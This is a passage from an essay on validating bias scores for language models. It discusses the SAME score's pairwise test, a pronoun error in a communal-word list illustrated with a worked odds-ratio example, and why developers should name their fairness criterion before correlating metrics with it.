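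*The SAME Score* (Schröder, Schulz and Hammer, 2024) uses a less demanding test for an embedding-based bias score. It keeps only the models whose bias in a practical task is more than one standard deviation from the average, and checks whether the score identifies the more biased model in each pair. This test suits a buyer who mainly wants to avoid the worst models, but it would overstate how well a score ranks typical models because it leaves out close comparisons.

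Schröder and colleagues expect only limited correlations on a full panel, because the data for the practical task add their own biases. A moderate correlation with the criterion can therefore be a good result.

### Is the criterion just another fairness metric?

A sceptic could object that selection gaps and word counts in letters are also fairness metrics that nobody has validated. This can be a serious problem with the reference letters, because the published list of "communal" words, which the study treats as stereotypically female, includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Suppose a model writes the same 1,000-word letter for a man and a woman, changing only the name and pronouns. Each letter has 20 possessives ("his" or "her"), five object pronouns ("him" or "her") and 25 other communal words, so the man's letter contains 30 words from the list and the woman's 50. The odds ratio is (50/950)/(30/970)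 = 1.70, where 1 would mean equal treatment. Averaging this with four unbiased categories gives a sexism score of 1.14.

This error would raise every model's score, but it would change their order only if some models used more possessives than others. The list is easy to fix, but the error is a reason to check a criterion as carefully as the metrics it is supposed to validate.

The objection is weaker when the criterion is the outcome someone cares about. A company that wants to know whether its tool shortlists men and women at the same rate can compare those rates directly, without inferring a hidden property from them. People may still disagree about which rates should be equal, and their choice can change which metric looks valid. In the essay task, Jensen–Shannon divergence correlated at 0.79 with the selection-rate gap but at −0.19 with the true-positive gap. A developer should therefore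 state the criterion, and the reason for choosing it, before calculating any correlations.

Evidence from one criterion also applies only to similar uses. In the audit by Guey and colleagues, the direction of bias depended on the task, so a composite that predicts the tone of reference letters could be wrong about hiring decisions. Testing the composite against several criteria and reporting each result separately would show which uses it works for.

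If a buyer has only one use in mind and can test every model on that task, the simplest solution is to use those test results instead of a composite score. A composite is more useful when the real task is expensive or slow to test, or when a developer does not yet know how customers will use the model.
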